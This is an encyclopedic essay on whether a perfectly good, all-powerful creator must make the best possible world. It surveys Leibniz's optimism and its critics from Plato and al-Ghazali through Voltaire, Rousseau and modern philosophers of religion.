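# Must a perfectly good creator make the best world? Maximizing and settling for good enough

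## The question and its basic terms

Must a perfectly good, all-knowing and all-powerful being make the best world it can, or may it make one that is merely good? Philosophers and theologians have disputed this for many centuries, mostly about God as Judaism, Christianity and Islam describe him. To maximize is to choose an option because none available is better. To settle for good enough is to choose an acceptable option while knowing that a better one is available. Writers on artificial intelligence have raised the question again in discussing superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human in nearly all fields. They raise it because a benevolent superintelligence might be able either to push the world toward the best outcome it could find or to leave people room to make a less perfect world of their own.

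### The argument that makes the question pressing

The trouble starts with a short argument.

1. A perfectly good, all-knowing and almighty creator would make the best world it could.
2. This world could have been better.
3. So this world has no such creator.

In *Theodicy* (1710), the German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz set out an opponent's argument as a syllogism. Anyone who does not choose the best course lacks power, knowledge or goodness. God did not choose the best course in making this world, so God lacks at least one of the three. A comparison with a human builder shows the argument's appeal. Someone who builds a mediocre house may not have known of a better plan or had the money for it. An almighty and all-knowing builder has neither excuse, so only a lack of goodness seems left to explain the mediocre house.

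Recent philosophers call a thing surpassable if something better of the same kind is possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Divine Freedom* gives one version of the argument that a surpassable world points to a surpassable maker. If the world that someone makes could have been better, then, other things being equal, the act of making it could have been better, morally or rationally. And if the act could have been better, then, other things being equal, so could the agent. But a perfectly good being is by definition unsurpassable in goodness. Lougheed (2022), in *God's Choice of a World*, puts the argument more briefly: a less than best world would be morally surpassable work, which a maximally great being supposedly cannot produce.

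The words "other things being equal" matter here because a worse result doesn't always come from a worse act. Two surgeons may operate with the same skill and care, and one patient lives while the other dies, but neither surgeon acted worse. Anyone who uses this point to deny that creating a worse world is a worse act has to explain how a being that knows and controls everything could leave part of the result to something besides its own choice.

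Leibniz denies that this world could have been better. Common sense suggests otherwise, since taking away one child's illness and keeping everything else the same would at first seem to improve the world. He grants that God could have made a world without evil, or no world at all, but denies that either would have been better, just as a general would prefer a great victory with a slight wound to no wound and no victory. His doctrine that the actual world is the best possible is called optimism, which in this debate does not mean a hopeful temper. In Voltaire's novel *Candide* (1759), Dr. Pangloss will not admit that anything is bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz on the Problem of Evil* observes that Pangloss seems to be a caricature of Leibniz's position.

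In 1972 the American philosopher Robert Adams denied that a perfectly good creator would have to make the best world, without disputing common sense. He argued that even if there is a best world, God could make a lesser one without wronging anyone or showing a defect of character. Other philosophers reject the same premise because they think there is no best world, so nobody could carry out an order to make it, just as nobody could name the largest whole number. William Rowe, another American philosopher, thought the absence of a best world made belief in God harder to defend, because if every world can be surpassed, anyone who makes one can be surpassed too.

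### Possible worlds, and what it is to make one actual

In this literature, a possible world is a complete way that everything could have been, from beginning to end, rather than a planet or a universe. A world in which Napoleon wins at Waterloo includes everything that happens before and after the battle, down to the last atom, along with angels and an afterlife if there are any. Someone who says that our world could have been better is therefore judging the entire course of things, most of which no human has seen.

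Philosophers disagree about what a possible world is. *God and Possible Worlds*, a survey of the field by Kraay, Chantler and Lougheed, identifies Alvin Plantinga's account as the most influential among philosophers of religion. On this account, possible worlds are abstract objects. They are complete states of affairs, more like exhaustive descriptions than places. David Lewis held that they are concrete things spread out in space and time, as real as our own surroundings, but he persuaded few philosophers. Plantinga's account fits the question about God more easily, because on his account all the descriptions exist, only one is true of reality, and God has some part in determining which.

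Philosophers distinguish actualizing a world, which means being responsible for the way everything is, from creating things. If God existed and created nothing, there would still be a way that everything is, namely God existing alone, and God would be responsible for it. God would therefore have actualized a world without creating anything.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, on the usual view, God exists necessarily, which means in every possible world, so he cannot stand outside the worlds when he actualizes one. It adds that he need not actualize a world all at once, since most believers hold that he keeps the world in being from moment to moment, and some that he occasionally intervenes. More important for the argument, he need not decide every detail. If a world contains genuinely random events, God can bring it about that dice are rolled without deciding how they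 land. If it contains creatures whose choices nothing determines in advance, they and God actualize the world jointly.

Plantinga also concluded from this that there are some possible worlds even an almighty being cannot actualize. Suppose that Eve, if left free in the garden, would take the fruit. There is a possible world in which she is just as free and refuses it, but whether that world becomes actual depends on Eve, and God cannot make her refuse freely. Careful versions of the argument are therefore about the best world that the creator *could actualize*, which may be less good than the best possible world.

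The argument also depends on the idea of perfect goodness, which is goodness that no possible being could exceed. This definition belongs to perfect being theology, the practice of working out what God is like from the idea of a greatest possible being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfect Goodness* describes this as still the dominant approach to philosophical theology, though not the only one.

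Being perfectly good takes more than never doing wrong. Suppose two neighbours both keep their promises and harm nobody, but only one also sits up at night with the sick. The other has broken no duty but is not as good a person. The "must" in "must God make the best world?" is ambiguous for the same reason. It may mean that a creator who made a lesser world would violate an obligation, or that a perfectly good being, given its character, would never make one. Rowe relies on this difference in his reply to Adams. He says Adams has shown at most that God has no obligation to make the best world, and that God's perfection might still require it.

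Keller argues in *On Perfect Goodness* that the concept of perfect goodness is incoherent. People who call God perfectly good usually mean both that God always performs the best possible act and that God has the greatest possible moral worth. Keller argues that nothing could have both of these necessarily, because someone who does the best thing freely deserves more credit than someone who could not have done otherwise. A believer would have to give up a great deal to accept this conclusion, but the argument does show that how good an act is and how much credit the agent earns for it are separate matters, so an argument about one may not settle the other.

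### Three ways to rank the worlds

Anyone who speaks of the best world assumes that worlds have an overall value and can be compared. Philosophers writing on the question mostly assume that such values exist. Kraay (2008), in *Creation, Actualization, and God's Choice Among Possible Worlds*, lists three forms the ranking might take. The numbers in these examples are invented and stand for value.

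1. One world is best. God can actualize three worlds, worth 10, 7 and 4. The world worth 10 is better than every rival, and the only question is whether God must choose it.
2. Several worlds are such that nothing surpasses them. They may be equal, as when two worlds are worth 10 and a third is worth 7. Or they may be incomparable, which means that neither is better than the other and they are not exactly as good either. Suppose one world scores 9 for happiness and 5 for knowledge, another scores 5 for happiness and 9 for knowledge, and there is no correct rate for trading the one against the other.
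3. No world is best. World 1 is worth 1, world 2 is worth 2, and so on without end. Whichever world God picks, the next one up is better.

We can tell equal worlds from incomparable ones by imagining a slight improvement to one of them. If two worlds are both worth 10 and one rises to 10.1, it is now the better of the two. If the happier of the two mixed worlds rises from 9 to 9.1 for happiness, it improves but may still be no better than the world with more knowledge.

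There may be no best world even if value has an upper limit. In a series of worlds worth 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on, no world reaches 1 and each is followed by a better one. A creator who picks the world worth 0.999 gives up less than 0.001 in value, whereas in a series worth 1, 2, 3 and so on, there is no limit to how much better another world could be than the one chosen. This difference matters to anyone who thinks that a small shortfall is forgivable in a perfect being but a vast one is not.

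Leibniz believed in a single best world, but the most common view among analytic philosophers of religion today appears to be that there is none. Richard Swinburne, for example, argues that for any world whose conscious inhabitants enjoy it, there is a better one with more such inhabitants. Thomas Aquinas held a related view in the Middle Ages, that God could always make better things than those he has made.

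It matters to the argument which ranking is right. If several worlds tie for best, the demand that God make "the best" needs only a small change: God should make one of the worlds that no other surpasses, which God can do. If every world is surpassed by another, God cannot meet even the revised demand. Then either some step in the argument from a surpassable world to a surpassable maker fails, or no perfectly good being could actualize any world.

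### Plato's craftsman and al-Ghazali's saying

The idea that a good maker makes the best is much older than Leibniz. In Plato's *Timaeus*, a dialogue of the fourth century BC, the philosopher Timaeus offers a probable account of why the world exists. He says that its maker was good, and that a good being is never jealous, so the maker wanted everything to be as much like himself as it could be (29–30). Timaeus adds that the best of makers could only do what is fairest, which is essentially the opening premise of the modern argument. But the maker wants everything good and nothing bad only "so far as this was attainable". He brings order to a visible world already in disorderly motion, rather than starting from nothing, so one can attribute whatever falls short of the best to the material. Benjamin Jowett, the dialogue's Victorian translator, reads Plato as saying that the conditions of matter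 limit the best. Someone who believes that God also made the matter cannot use this explanation.

Abu Hamid al-Ghazali, the Muslim theologian who died in 1111, did believe that, and defended the perfection of the world anyway. Ormsby's *Theodicy in Islamic Thought* translates the controversial passage from al-Ghazali's *Revival of the Religious Sciences*. Al-Ghazali imagines that God gives every creature the intelligence of the cleverest and the knowledge of the most learned, shows them all the consequences of things, and tells them to arrange this world and the next. Working together, they would have no reason to add or remove even a gnat's wing. Al-Ghazali holds that nothing more excellent or more complete is possible. If it were, and God could make it but withheld it, God would be miserly and unjust. If God could not make it, God would be incapable, and no God is incapable. He explains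 suffering by saying that without illness the healthy would not enjoy their health, and that it is just to cut off a gangrenous hand to save a life.

Ormsby warns against reading this as a closely reasoned proof. Al-Ghazali was urging his readers to trust in God and not despair over what happened to them. Such trust is a stage on the path of the Sufis, the mystics of Islam. Later readers still treated what he wrote as doctrine and condensed it into a rhyming Arabic formula: "There is not in possibility anything more wonderful than what is." They fought over it into the nineteenth century. A mob in Damascus nearly killed al-Biqa'i (died 1480), one of the formula's bitterest critics, after the contents of his treatise became known.

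Hamdan ibn Uthman al-Jaza'iri, a nineteenth-century defender of al-Ghazali, summarized the objections, the gravest of which concerned God's power. According to orthodox belief, there is no limit to what God can make, so he can create a world more excellent than this one, another more excellent than that, and so on for ever. The objectors thus used the claim that no world is best to defend God's omnipotence. People on both sides noticed that al-Ghazali had affirmed in other works that God's power is limitless. But the objection depends on the assumption that something better is possible. If nothing better is possible, God's not making it is no more a weakness than his not making a square circle.

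The remaining objections concerned freedom and obligation. The saying seemed to support the philosophers who thought that God creates out of a necessity in his own nature and not by choice. It was also too close to the view of the Mu'tazilites, a theological school which taught that God is obliged to do what is best for his creatures. Al-Ghazali belonged to the rival Ash'arite school, which held that God had no obligation to create anything, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Al-Ghazālī (c. 1056–1111)* explains. The same article records a simpler complaint from later theologians, that the world would obviously be better with less suffering.

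## Leibniz on what makes a world the best, and why it contains evil

Leibniz's argument that this is the best possible world is mostly a priori. It relies on the nature of God, and on little about the world except that it exists and might not have. Strickland (2006) points out in *Leibniz Reinterpreted* that Leibniz often admitted that the world doesn't look like the best. Leibniz gives the parts of the argument at different points in *Theodicy*.

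1. Everything in the world could have been otherwise. Matter could have had other shapes and motions, in another order. The reason why this world exists must therefore lie outside it, in a being that exists necessarily.
2. Infinitely many other worlds were equally possible. Whatever produced this one must have had them all in view, which takes understanding. It must have settled on one, which takes will, and made its choice effective, which takes power.
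3. This being is perfect in all three respects. God's understanding surveys every possible world, his goodness inclines him to the best, and his power produces it.
4. Nothing happens without a sufficient reason, a reason why it is so and not otherwise. God therefore had a reason to prefer this world, and only its greater goodness could have given him one.
5. So this world is better than every other possible world.

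Leibniz says that in the step 3 survey, God combines possible creatures into whole histories, each with infinitely many creatures in it, and compares the histories. None of this takes time. God has to choose because not all possible things can exist together in one world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if any set of possible things made a possible world, and a world's value were the sum of the values of the things in it, the best world would contain everything possible.

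Step 4 needs the assumption that a lesser good would not have been reason enough. Leibniz defends this assumption in *Theodicy* by arguing that a smaller good counts as an evil when choosing it means losing a larger one. In *Discourse on Metaphysics* (1686), he adds that to show that an architect could have done better is to find fault with the building. Saying that God's world is at least better than many others would not answer this criticism, because the series of worse worlds is endless and the same would be true of any world. Leibniz also holds that God would have created nothing if there had been no best world, and that God chooses the best freely. Both claims are controversial.

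The argument is only as strong as the case for the God it assumes. A critic who thinks the world could obviously be better can reverse it and conclude that no such God exists. Lane (2010), in *Leibniz’s Best World Claim Restructured*, notes that some philosophers do treat it as a refutation of divine perfection. Leibniz therefore needs an account of "best" that a world with this many flaws could still satisfy.

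### Simplicity, variety and the happiness of minds

Leibniz's fullest short statement of his standard is in the *Discourse*, where he describes the most perfect world as "the simplest in hypotheses and the richest in phenomena". The hypotheses are the world's basic laws or principles, and the phenomena are everything that happens in it. He compares God to a geometer who finds the neatest construction for a problem, and to an author who fits the most truths into the smallest book.

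Leibniz asks for simplicity as well as order because any world God made would have followed some rule. Similarly, if someone scatters dots on paper at random, a curve with some equation will always pass through them in the order they were drawn. We call a result irregular when its rule is extremely complicated.

Richness means variety, not bulk. Lane suggests modern measures for both simplicity and richness. The simplest laws are those that the shortest computer program can specify. For variety, he borrows a measure from the physicists Julian Barbour and Lee Smolin, based on how easily observers can tell where they are by looking around. A glance at a few houses is enough in a town with winding streets and irregular clusters of houses. A town of the same size on a uniform grid has less variety because observers have to see many more houses to tell where they are.

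Harmony is variety held together by order. In *Monadology*, Leibniz explains how a world can have a great deal of both. Just as a single city looks different from every side, each simple substance (the basic unit of his metaphysics) reflects the one universe from its own point of view, so one set of things yields endlessly many appearances. In a passage of *Principles of Nature and Grace* quoted by Lane, Leibniz says that God's plan combines "the greatest variety together with the greatest order" and gets the greatest effect by the simplest means.

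The remaining criterion is the happiness of minds. In the *Discourse*, Leibniz calls it God's principal aim, which God pursues as far as the general harmony permits. He is more guarded in *Theodicy*, where the happiness of rational creatures is one of God's aims, but not the whole or final one. He is certain that God values a man more than a lion, but not certain that God would prefer one man to the whole species of lions.

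Scholars disagree about how these criteria fit together, including whether God must trade simplicity against variety. The *Discourse* suggests that he must, since Leibniz says there that the two must be in balance, like the cost of a building and its size and beauty. God doesn't spend money, but Leibniz says that in matters of wisdom independent decrees take the place of expense. In *Theodicy*, Leibniz comes closer to saying that simplicity and variety rise together. He argues there that intricate methods take up room and time that God could have used better, so the two conditions can be reduced to the single condition of producing as much perfection as possible.

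An example shows what is at stake. The numbers are invented.

| World | Laws | Kinds of phenomena | Happiness of minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 60 | 40 |
| C | 6 | 90 | 30 |
| D | 12 | 70 | 50 |

Suppose God balances simplicity against variety. If he divides the number of kinds of phenomena by the number of laws, B comes first with 20, then C with 15, A with 10 and D with just under 6. If he instead subtracts 5 from the number of kinds for every law, C comes first with 60, then B with 45, D with 10 and A with 5. Which world is best therefore depends on how God weighs simplicity against variety, and Leibniz never specifies this.

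If simplicity matters only because it makes room for more, variety determines the order, which is C, D, B, A. If the happiness of minds comes first, the order is D, B, C, A.

Lane thinks that simplicity and variety can help or hinder each other, depending on how many laws a world already has. He draws on a curve by the physicist Max Tegmark, on which extra laws at first make a world richer and later make it poorer, because the laws begin to interfere with one another. Lane compares this to a legal system so complicated that it brings the economy to a halt. In the table, C has both fewer laws and more variety than D, so a God who cared only about those two qualities would never choose D. Among A, B and C, however, more variety requires more laws. Lane adds that we can't say where the best combination lies on that part of the curve unless we know what the world is for, just as an engineer can't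 weigh an aircraft's speed against its payload without knowing whether it will be a crop duster or a passenger jet.

Commentators also disagree about where happiness ranks. Strickland reports that several of them, including G. H. R. Parkinson and Donald Rutherford, take Leibniz's best world to contain the greatest possible amounts of metaphysical, physical and moral good, which are roughly perfection, happiness and virtue. On their view, more perfection brings more happiness and virtue, so they would have to say that the table misdescribes what is possible, since no world in it ranks highest in everything. Strickland replies that the texts don't establish this. When Leibniz says that God produced all the happiness "whereof the best plan of the universe is capable", he leaves open that a worse plan might have contained more. Strickland's reading seems safer, and it fits a remark in *Theodicy*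 that would otherwise be hard to explain. Leibniz says there that if the happiness of rational creatures were God's only aim, perhaps neither sin nor unhappiness would ever occur.

Leibniz concedes a good deal to the critic with that remark. There may be a possible world, like D, in which minds are better off than here and that God passed over for the sake of something else.

### Three kinds of evil and two kinds of will

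Leibniz distinguishes metaphysical evil, which is mere imperfection, from physical evil, which is suffering, and moral evil, which is sin. Metaphysical evil is unavoidable in any world with creatures, because God could not give a creature every perfection without making it a God. Every creature is therefore limited, so it can't know everything and is liable to make mistakes and do wrong.

Leibniz illustrates this with loaded boats drifting down a river. The current moves them all, but the heavier boats go more slowly because of their own inertia. In the same way, God causes whatever is positive in a creature's action, while the creature's limits account for what is missing from it. As a young man, Leibniz had ridiculed this kind of answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an early essay in which he says that one cannot take credit for two strokes of the bow on a violin and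 disown the discord they make.

The boat analogy explains at most how sin is possible. Limited creatures might still never sin, and Leibniz admits that God could perhaps have made some that by nature always had a good will. He says that it was not feasible to give every rational creature so great a perfection, and that the general order requires creatures of different degrees. So he appeals to the plan of the whole, in which evil is a concomitant, something that comes along with a good without being the aim. He cites with approval an example from the ancient Stoic Chrysippus. The human head had to be made of thin, fine bones to serve its purpose, so it breaks easily, although it was not designed to break.

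Leibniz explains how a good God can want such a plan by using an old distinction between two kinds of will. God's antecedent will is his inclination toward each good and against each evil, taken singly. It includes the wish to save everyone and to prevent all sin. His consequent will is the final decision that results when all these inclinations combine, and it aims at the best whole. Leibniz compares this to mechanics. If one force pushes a ball north and another pushes it east, the ball goes northeast, and each force has had its effect as far as the other allowed. God's wish to save a particular sinner is similarly real, though it does not prevail.

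Leibniz uses the distinction to describe God's attitude to each kind of evil. God may will suffering as a penalty, or as a means to some greater good. He never wills sin, even as a means. He only permits it, because the best plan must include it. Leibniz's example is an officer guarding an important post in time of danger. Two soldiers in the town are about to kill each other, and the officer could stop them only by leaving the post. If he stays, he permits the killing but does not will it.

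Leibniz condemns a queen who commits a crime to save the state, or even permits one, because the crime is certain and the danger to the state is not. God, by contrast, knows exactly what the best plan contains, and in Leibniz's view he would fail in what he owes to his own goodness if he chose any other plan.

The officer's case differs from God's because the officer did not put the two soldiers in the town or set the post so far away, whereas God decides whether the soldiers, the town and the danger will exist. God also sustains both men while they fight. So God could be excused only if he had no better plan to choose. The distinction between willing sin and permitting it describes his attitude to the sin, but it would not excuse him if a better world had been available.

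### Sextus Tarquinius and the pyramid of worlds

Leibniz ends *Theodicy* with a story that illustrates these ideas. He takes its opening from the Renaissance humanist Lorenzo Valla. Sextus Tarquinius, the son of the last king of Rome, asks the oracle of Apollo about his future and learns that he will die poor and in exile. When he protests, Apollo replies that he knows the future but does not make it. Valla uses this to show that foreknowledge does not take away freedom, but he declines to explain why Jupiter gave Sextus a wicked character.

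In Leibniz's continuation of the story, Sextus goes to Jupiter's temple at Dodona and demands a better lot or a better heart. Jupiter tells him he will be wise and happy if he gives up Rome. Sextus refuses to give up the hope of a crown and leaves. Theodorus, the high priest, asks why Jupiter did not give Sextus a different will, and Jupiter sends him to Athens to see Pallas, Jupiter's daughter. In a dream she shows Theodorus a palace in which every hall is a possible world. In one hall a Sextus obeys the god, buys a small garden in a city like Corinth, finds treasure in it and dies old and beloved. In another a Sextus goes to Thrace, marries the king's daughter and inherits the throne.

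The halls form a pyramid and grow more beautiful toward the top. The pyramid has an apex but no base, because below every world there are endlessly many worse ones. The hall at the apex is the actual world, and it is so beautiful that Theodorus faints. In it Sextus storms out of the temple, goes to Rome, rapes his friend's wife and ends up beaten and in exile. His crime leads to Rome becoming free and a great empire arising, but Pallas says that even this is nothing compared with the worth of the whole world.

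Pallas says that the happy men in the other halls are other men who resemble Sextus, because the real Sextus carries with him everything he will ever do. Jupiter therefore could not make this very man good. He could only bring him into existence or leave him out.

The story also has nobody speak for the woman. By the same reasoning, she belongs to this world alone, and Jupiter could not have created her without the assault. She might still think her life worth having, but that would be a different defence from Pallas's, which is entirely about the beauty of the whole.

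### Would a world without evil be better?

Leibniz rejects the view that God should have left evil out of the world. He argues that everything in a world is connected, like an ocean, where the slightest movement spreads to any distance. So if the smallest evil were missing, this would no longer be the world that God found best.

A world without one particular toothache would be different from ours, but not necessarily worse. Leibniz admits that he cannot show it to be worse by comparing the two, because he would have to compare infinities. He instead tells his reader to judge from the fact that God chose this world. His reply to the critic therefore depends on the a priori argument. Without that argument, the connections between things show only that an evil *may* be indispensable. Leibniz rightly says that this is enough to answer an objection, but it is not enough to show that the world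 is the best.

Leibniz argues that a flawed part can belong to a flawless whole. People assume that the best whole would have the best possible parts, just as the shortest road between two towns takes the shortest route to any village along the way. But one can cut up the squares on the two short sides of a right-angled triangle and fit the pieces together into the square on the long side. If some pieces are missing, the rest look ugly where they are, and one could arrange them more attractively on their own, but that would spoil the complete square. Leibniz thinks that we are like someone who sees only some of the pieces.

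Pierre Bayle, the French philosopher whose objections *Theodicy* answers at length, thought it unworthy of an almighty being to settle for laws that hurt some creatures. Human lawmakers do so because their knowledge is limited, he argued, but nothing should be easier for God than a plan that is simple, fruitful and good for every creature at once. Leibniz replied that the plan God chose is not good for every creature at every moment, so no such plan can have been the best. This reply again assumes that God chose the best.

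Unlike the pieces of a square, people care where they are placed. Even if my suffering makes the whole better, it does not follow that I am better off or have no complaint. Leibniz recognizes this difficulty in his reply to the Stoic emperor Marcus Aurelius, who had advised people to love whatever happens to them because it serves the universe and its governor. Leibniz answers that an evil for me is still an evil even if it is good for my master, unless the good comes back to me.

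Leibniz believes that the good that suffering serves does come back to the sufferers, at least to those who love God. Elsewhere in his book he says that people who suffer through wrongdoing in which they had no part can be sure that their suffering prepares a greater happiness for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that he meant the book to console such people. An innocent person who ends up happier because of their suffering has been treated very differently from one whose suffering only makes the world as a whole better.

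But Leibniz does not promise this to everyone. He keeps to the established doctrine that far more people are damned than saved, and says that their misery may be almost nothing compared with the good in the rest of the universe. He also says that if reason did people more harm than good, which he denies, God might still have been right to give it to them for the sake of the universe. He would presumably add that the damned are to blame for their condition, which may explain why their punishment is just. But the world is still not good for them, and Jupiter knew what Sextus would do before bringing him into existence. For those whom no later good repays, God's only excuse is that every other world was worse overall. Whether that is enough depends on whether one may impose a loss on one person to benefit others, and Leibniz's ranking of worlds does not address that question.

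### Franklin's defence: how the parts of a world constrain one another

The mathematician James Franklin (2022) thinks that critics give up on Leibniz too quickly because they trust their imagination. In *The Global/Local Distinction Vindicates Leibniz's Theodicy*, he argues that many things are possible in any one place but impossible everywhere at once, for mathematical reasons that even God cannot change.

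His simplest example is a carpet slightly too big for its room. Flattening the bump in one place makes it come up in another. Another example is the Königsberg puzzle, in which seven bridges joined four pieces of land and nobody could find a walk that crossed each bridge exactly once. Leonhard Euler proved in the eighteenth century that no such walk exists. A walker who passes through a piece of land arrives by one bridge and leaves by another, so every piece except the first and the last needs an even number of bridges. In Königsberg all four had an odd number. The walker can easily choose a bridge at each step but cannot complete the whole walk.

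Franklin thinks musical tuning is closer to Leibniz's problem, because one can speak of a best compromise in tuning. Two notes a fifth apart sound purest when their frequencies are in the ratio 3:2, and two notes a major sixth apart when the ratio is 5:3. With twelve notes to the octave, no tuning makes all such intervals pure. Modern pianos spread the error by making every step equal, so that each note's frequency is the twelfth root of 2 times that of the note below. This makes the fifth about 1.498 instead of 1.5, which few people notice, and the sixth about 1.682 instead of 1.667, which is noticeably sharp, so someone who hears only the sixth will think the tuner should have done better.

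Franklin applies this to the thought that God could at least have spared someone a stubbed toe. Suppose we replaced the small region of space and time in which the toe meets the table with something pleasanter. Under the actual laws, the events just before would have led to the stubbing, so the new world must have different laws at the edge of the region. Or suppose that pain never rose above a moderate level, though people remembered it as worse. Then the laws connecting injuries with pain, and pain with memory, would be different too. We overlook these changes when we picture the improvement because laws are invisible. Franklin admits that this depends on what laws are. If they are only summaries of what happens, as some philosophers hold, a local change may have no consequences elsewhere.

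The argument succeeds against anyone who thinks that improving a world is as easy as imagining the improvement, but it does not show that any actual evil is indispensable. Each of Franklin's examples holds something fixed, such as the size of the carpet or the number of notes, and he grants that God could have made a different carpet or different bridges. A critic can likewise ask why God didn't choose other laws, or make an occasional exception to the actual ones. Leibniz would say that any such world loses more in order and variety than it gains, but the mathematics of carpets and pianos doesn't show this, and Franklin doesn't claim that it does. He says that the theory is not plausible in isolation, and that it makes sense only to someone who already has substantial reasons to believe in a good God.

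Franklin's version is also more modest than Leibniz's. If there is no single best world, Franklin takes "best possible" to mean "in the superlatively good range". He values moral good far more than beauty, and he thinks God has to work around creatures' free choices, as a chess player does with an opponent's moves. Leibniz thought the plans God compared already included those choices.

Franklin also has an answer for those who "draw the short straw". A general who must fight chooses the plan with the fewest casualties. The soldiers who die under it may resent their luck, but they can't say the general should have chosen otherwise, since more would have died under any other plan. Similarly, we do not condemn the driver of a runaway trolley who steers it toward one person to avoid killing five. Franklin thinks God's choice of a world is forced in this way, and that the victims can take some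 comfort that their suffering was not pointless.

The general and the driver cannot avoid every death, but God, it seems, could have done so by creating nothing. In Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, Ivan asks whether his brother would build a happy world for humanity if he had to torture one small child to do it, and his brother says no. Franklin replies first that we don't know whether an empty world is possible. A follower of Leibniz can't easily use this reply, because Leibniz says outright that God could have refrained from creating any world. Franklin's second reply is that most of us would hesitate to press a button that made the whole world never have existed, and that most people go on having children although they know that human lives contain great suffering. Once we hesitate, Franklin says, we are weighing whole scenarios against each other, as Leibniz's God does. But parents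 accept a risk that they hope will not come about, whereas Leibniz's God would know beforehand which child was going to suffer, and how much.

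## Voltaire, the Lisbon earthquake and the decline of optimism

The first reviewers of *Theodicy* described Leibniz's doctrine of the best world without taking sides. In the 1720s it won a large following in Germany, largely because the philosopher Christian Wolff adopted it, and in the early 1740s it still had able defenders in France and Switzerland. But *Staying Optimistic* (Strickland, 2019), a history of the doctrine's reception, shows that many of its supporters and opponents knew it only at second hand. In 1737 a reviewer, probably the Jesuit mathematician Louis-Bertrand Castel, introduced the name "optimism" as a term of abuse and described *Theodicy* as "so vaunted and perhaps so little known".

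### Pope's "right" and Leibniz's "best"

Many readers met a similar idea in *Essay on Man* (1733) by the English poet Alexander Pope. Pope wrote that infinite wisdom must form the best of all possible systems. He combined this with the old idea of a great chain of being, in which creatures occupy every degree of perfection from nothingness up to God, and removing any link would damage the whole. He concluded that "Whatever is, is RIGHT." Pope later insisted that he had not read a line of Leibniz when he wrote the poem.

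French writers turned Pope's phrase into *tout est bien*, "all is good", and attributed it to Leibniz as well. Rodriguez-Pereyra, in *Rousseau versus Voltaire on Optimism*, finds two mistakes in this. Pope did not deny evil, since just before his slogan he says that all partial evil is universal good. Leibniz was comparing this world with other possible worlds, and "this world is the best" neither implies nor follows from "everything is good". Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one world contains 10 units of good and no evil, while another contains 100 units of good and 5 of evil. Everything in the first world is good, but the second is better overall.

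In June 1753 the Royal Academy of Sciences in Berlin chose Pope's system as the subject of its 1755 essay prize. Entrants had to explain what "All is good" meant, compare it with optimism, and offer arguments to confirm or destroy the system. Of at least 18 entrants, only one is known to have favoured optimism. The Academy's president, Pierre-Louis Maupertuis, insisted on a winner critical of Leibniz. The prize went to Adolf Friedrich Reinhard, secretary to a German duke, and the favourable essay came second.

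Reinhard maintained that Pope and Leibniz taught exactly the same thing, though he quoted Pope often and never cited Leibniz. His most original objection to optimism was that perfection consists in achieving one's ends, and that there are usually several equally good ways to do so. A pleasure house, for example, may be equally good on different sites and with different decoration. Reinhard thought God probably had the same freedom, so there was no single best world that he had to choose. Strickland points out that no optimist defined perfection in this way. Even if several worlds tied for best, most of Leibniz's defence of God would stand.

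### The earthquake and Voltaire's poem

On the morning of 1 November 1755, when many people in Lisbon were at Mass for All Saints' Day, an earthquake shook the city for several minutes. A tsunami flooded the lower part of the city, and fires then burned for about five days.

Scholars still disagree about how many people died. Rodriguez-Pereyra cites a current estimate of 15,000 to 20,000 deaths, with up to 10,000 of them in Lisbon. The economist Pereira (2006), in *The Opportunity of a Disaster*, compares parish records from before and after the disaster and estimates 30,000 to 40,000 deaths in Lisbon, and 40,000 to 50,000 in Portugal, Spain and Morocco together. He finds more than 25,000 people missing, even after allowing for some who moved away, and adds young children, whom the records omit. His estimate depends on how many survivors left the city for good. Pereira doubts that there was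 an exodus, but Araújo (2021), in *The 1755 Lisbon Earthquake*, describes rich and poor fleeing to the countryside and the authorities forcing people to return.

On 24 November Voltaire wrote in a letter that it would be hard to explain how the laws of motion produce such disasters "in the best of all possible worlds". He developed the complaint in *Poem on the Lisbon Disaster*, published in 1756 and subtitled as an examination of the axiom "All is well". He puts the dead at a hundred thousand, as some early reports did, and goes through the explanations a defender of God might offer.

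Against the claim that the earthquake was a punishment, Voltaire asks what crime the infants who died at their mothers' breasts had committed, and whether Lisbon had more vices than London, Paris or Madrid. Against the claim that it was necessary, he asks whether the universe would have been worse without it, since a God with unlimited means could have let the fire break out in a desert. Against the claim that it served the good of others, he asks whether it would console the dying to hear that strangers will rebuild their palaces and that the north will grow rich on their losses. He describes a vulture that eats its prey, an eagle that kills the vulture, a man who shoots the eagle, and the birds that eat the man when he falls in battle. Each death benefits some other creature, but Voltaire cannot believe that these losses add up to a general good.

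Voltaire complains that Leibniz never explains what invisible bonds tie our pleasures to so much pain, or why the innocent suffer along with the guilty. Rodriguez-Pereyra considers this a powerful criticism, though it makes Leibniz's optimism less credible without refuting it. Leibniz had relied on God's perfection to guarantee that such bonds exist. Voltaire has no rival explanation and sides with Pierre Bayle, who taught him to doubt.

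Voltaire's poem on the Lisbon earthquake ends with the hope that all will be well one day. He added lines expressing this hope after friends, alarmed by his pessimism, urged him to moderate it. In his own copy, he called the hope frail and turned the last line into a question.

### Rousseau's reply and *Candide*

The philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau answered on 18 August 1756 with his *Letter to Voltaire Regarding the Poem on the Lisbon Earthquake*. He said that optimism consoled him in the same sufferings that Voltaire called unbearable. Pope and Leibniz told him to be patient, because God had done as well for mankind as he could. Rousseau found Voltaire's message worse, because it told him that an almighty God could have prevented all his troubles and had not done so.

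Rousseau also blamed people for much of the damage. He pointed out that nature had not built twenty thousand houses of six or seven storeys in Lisbon. He argued that if the inhabitants had spread out, they could have fled at the first shock, and that many died because they stayed to save clothes, papers or money. Human choices may account for part of the death toll, but a God who foresaw where people would build could have put the earthquake elsewhere. Blaming people also doesn't explain animal suffering that no human caused, such as Rodriguez-Pereyra's example of an animal that burns to death in a fire started by lightning.

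Rousseau's position was easier to defend when he replaced "all is good" with "the whole is good". He thought that nobody could directly prove or disprove this claim without knowing how the entire universe is made and what its author intends. His own confidence came from feeling and from the hope of another life. He remarked that Voltaire, who was rich and famous, found only evil on earth, while he himself, poor and incurably ill, found that all was well.

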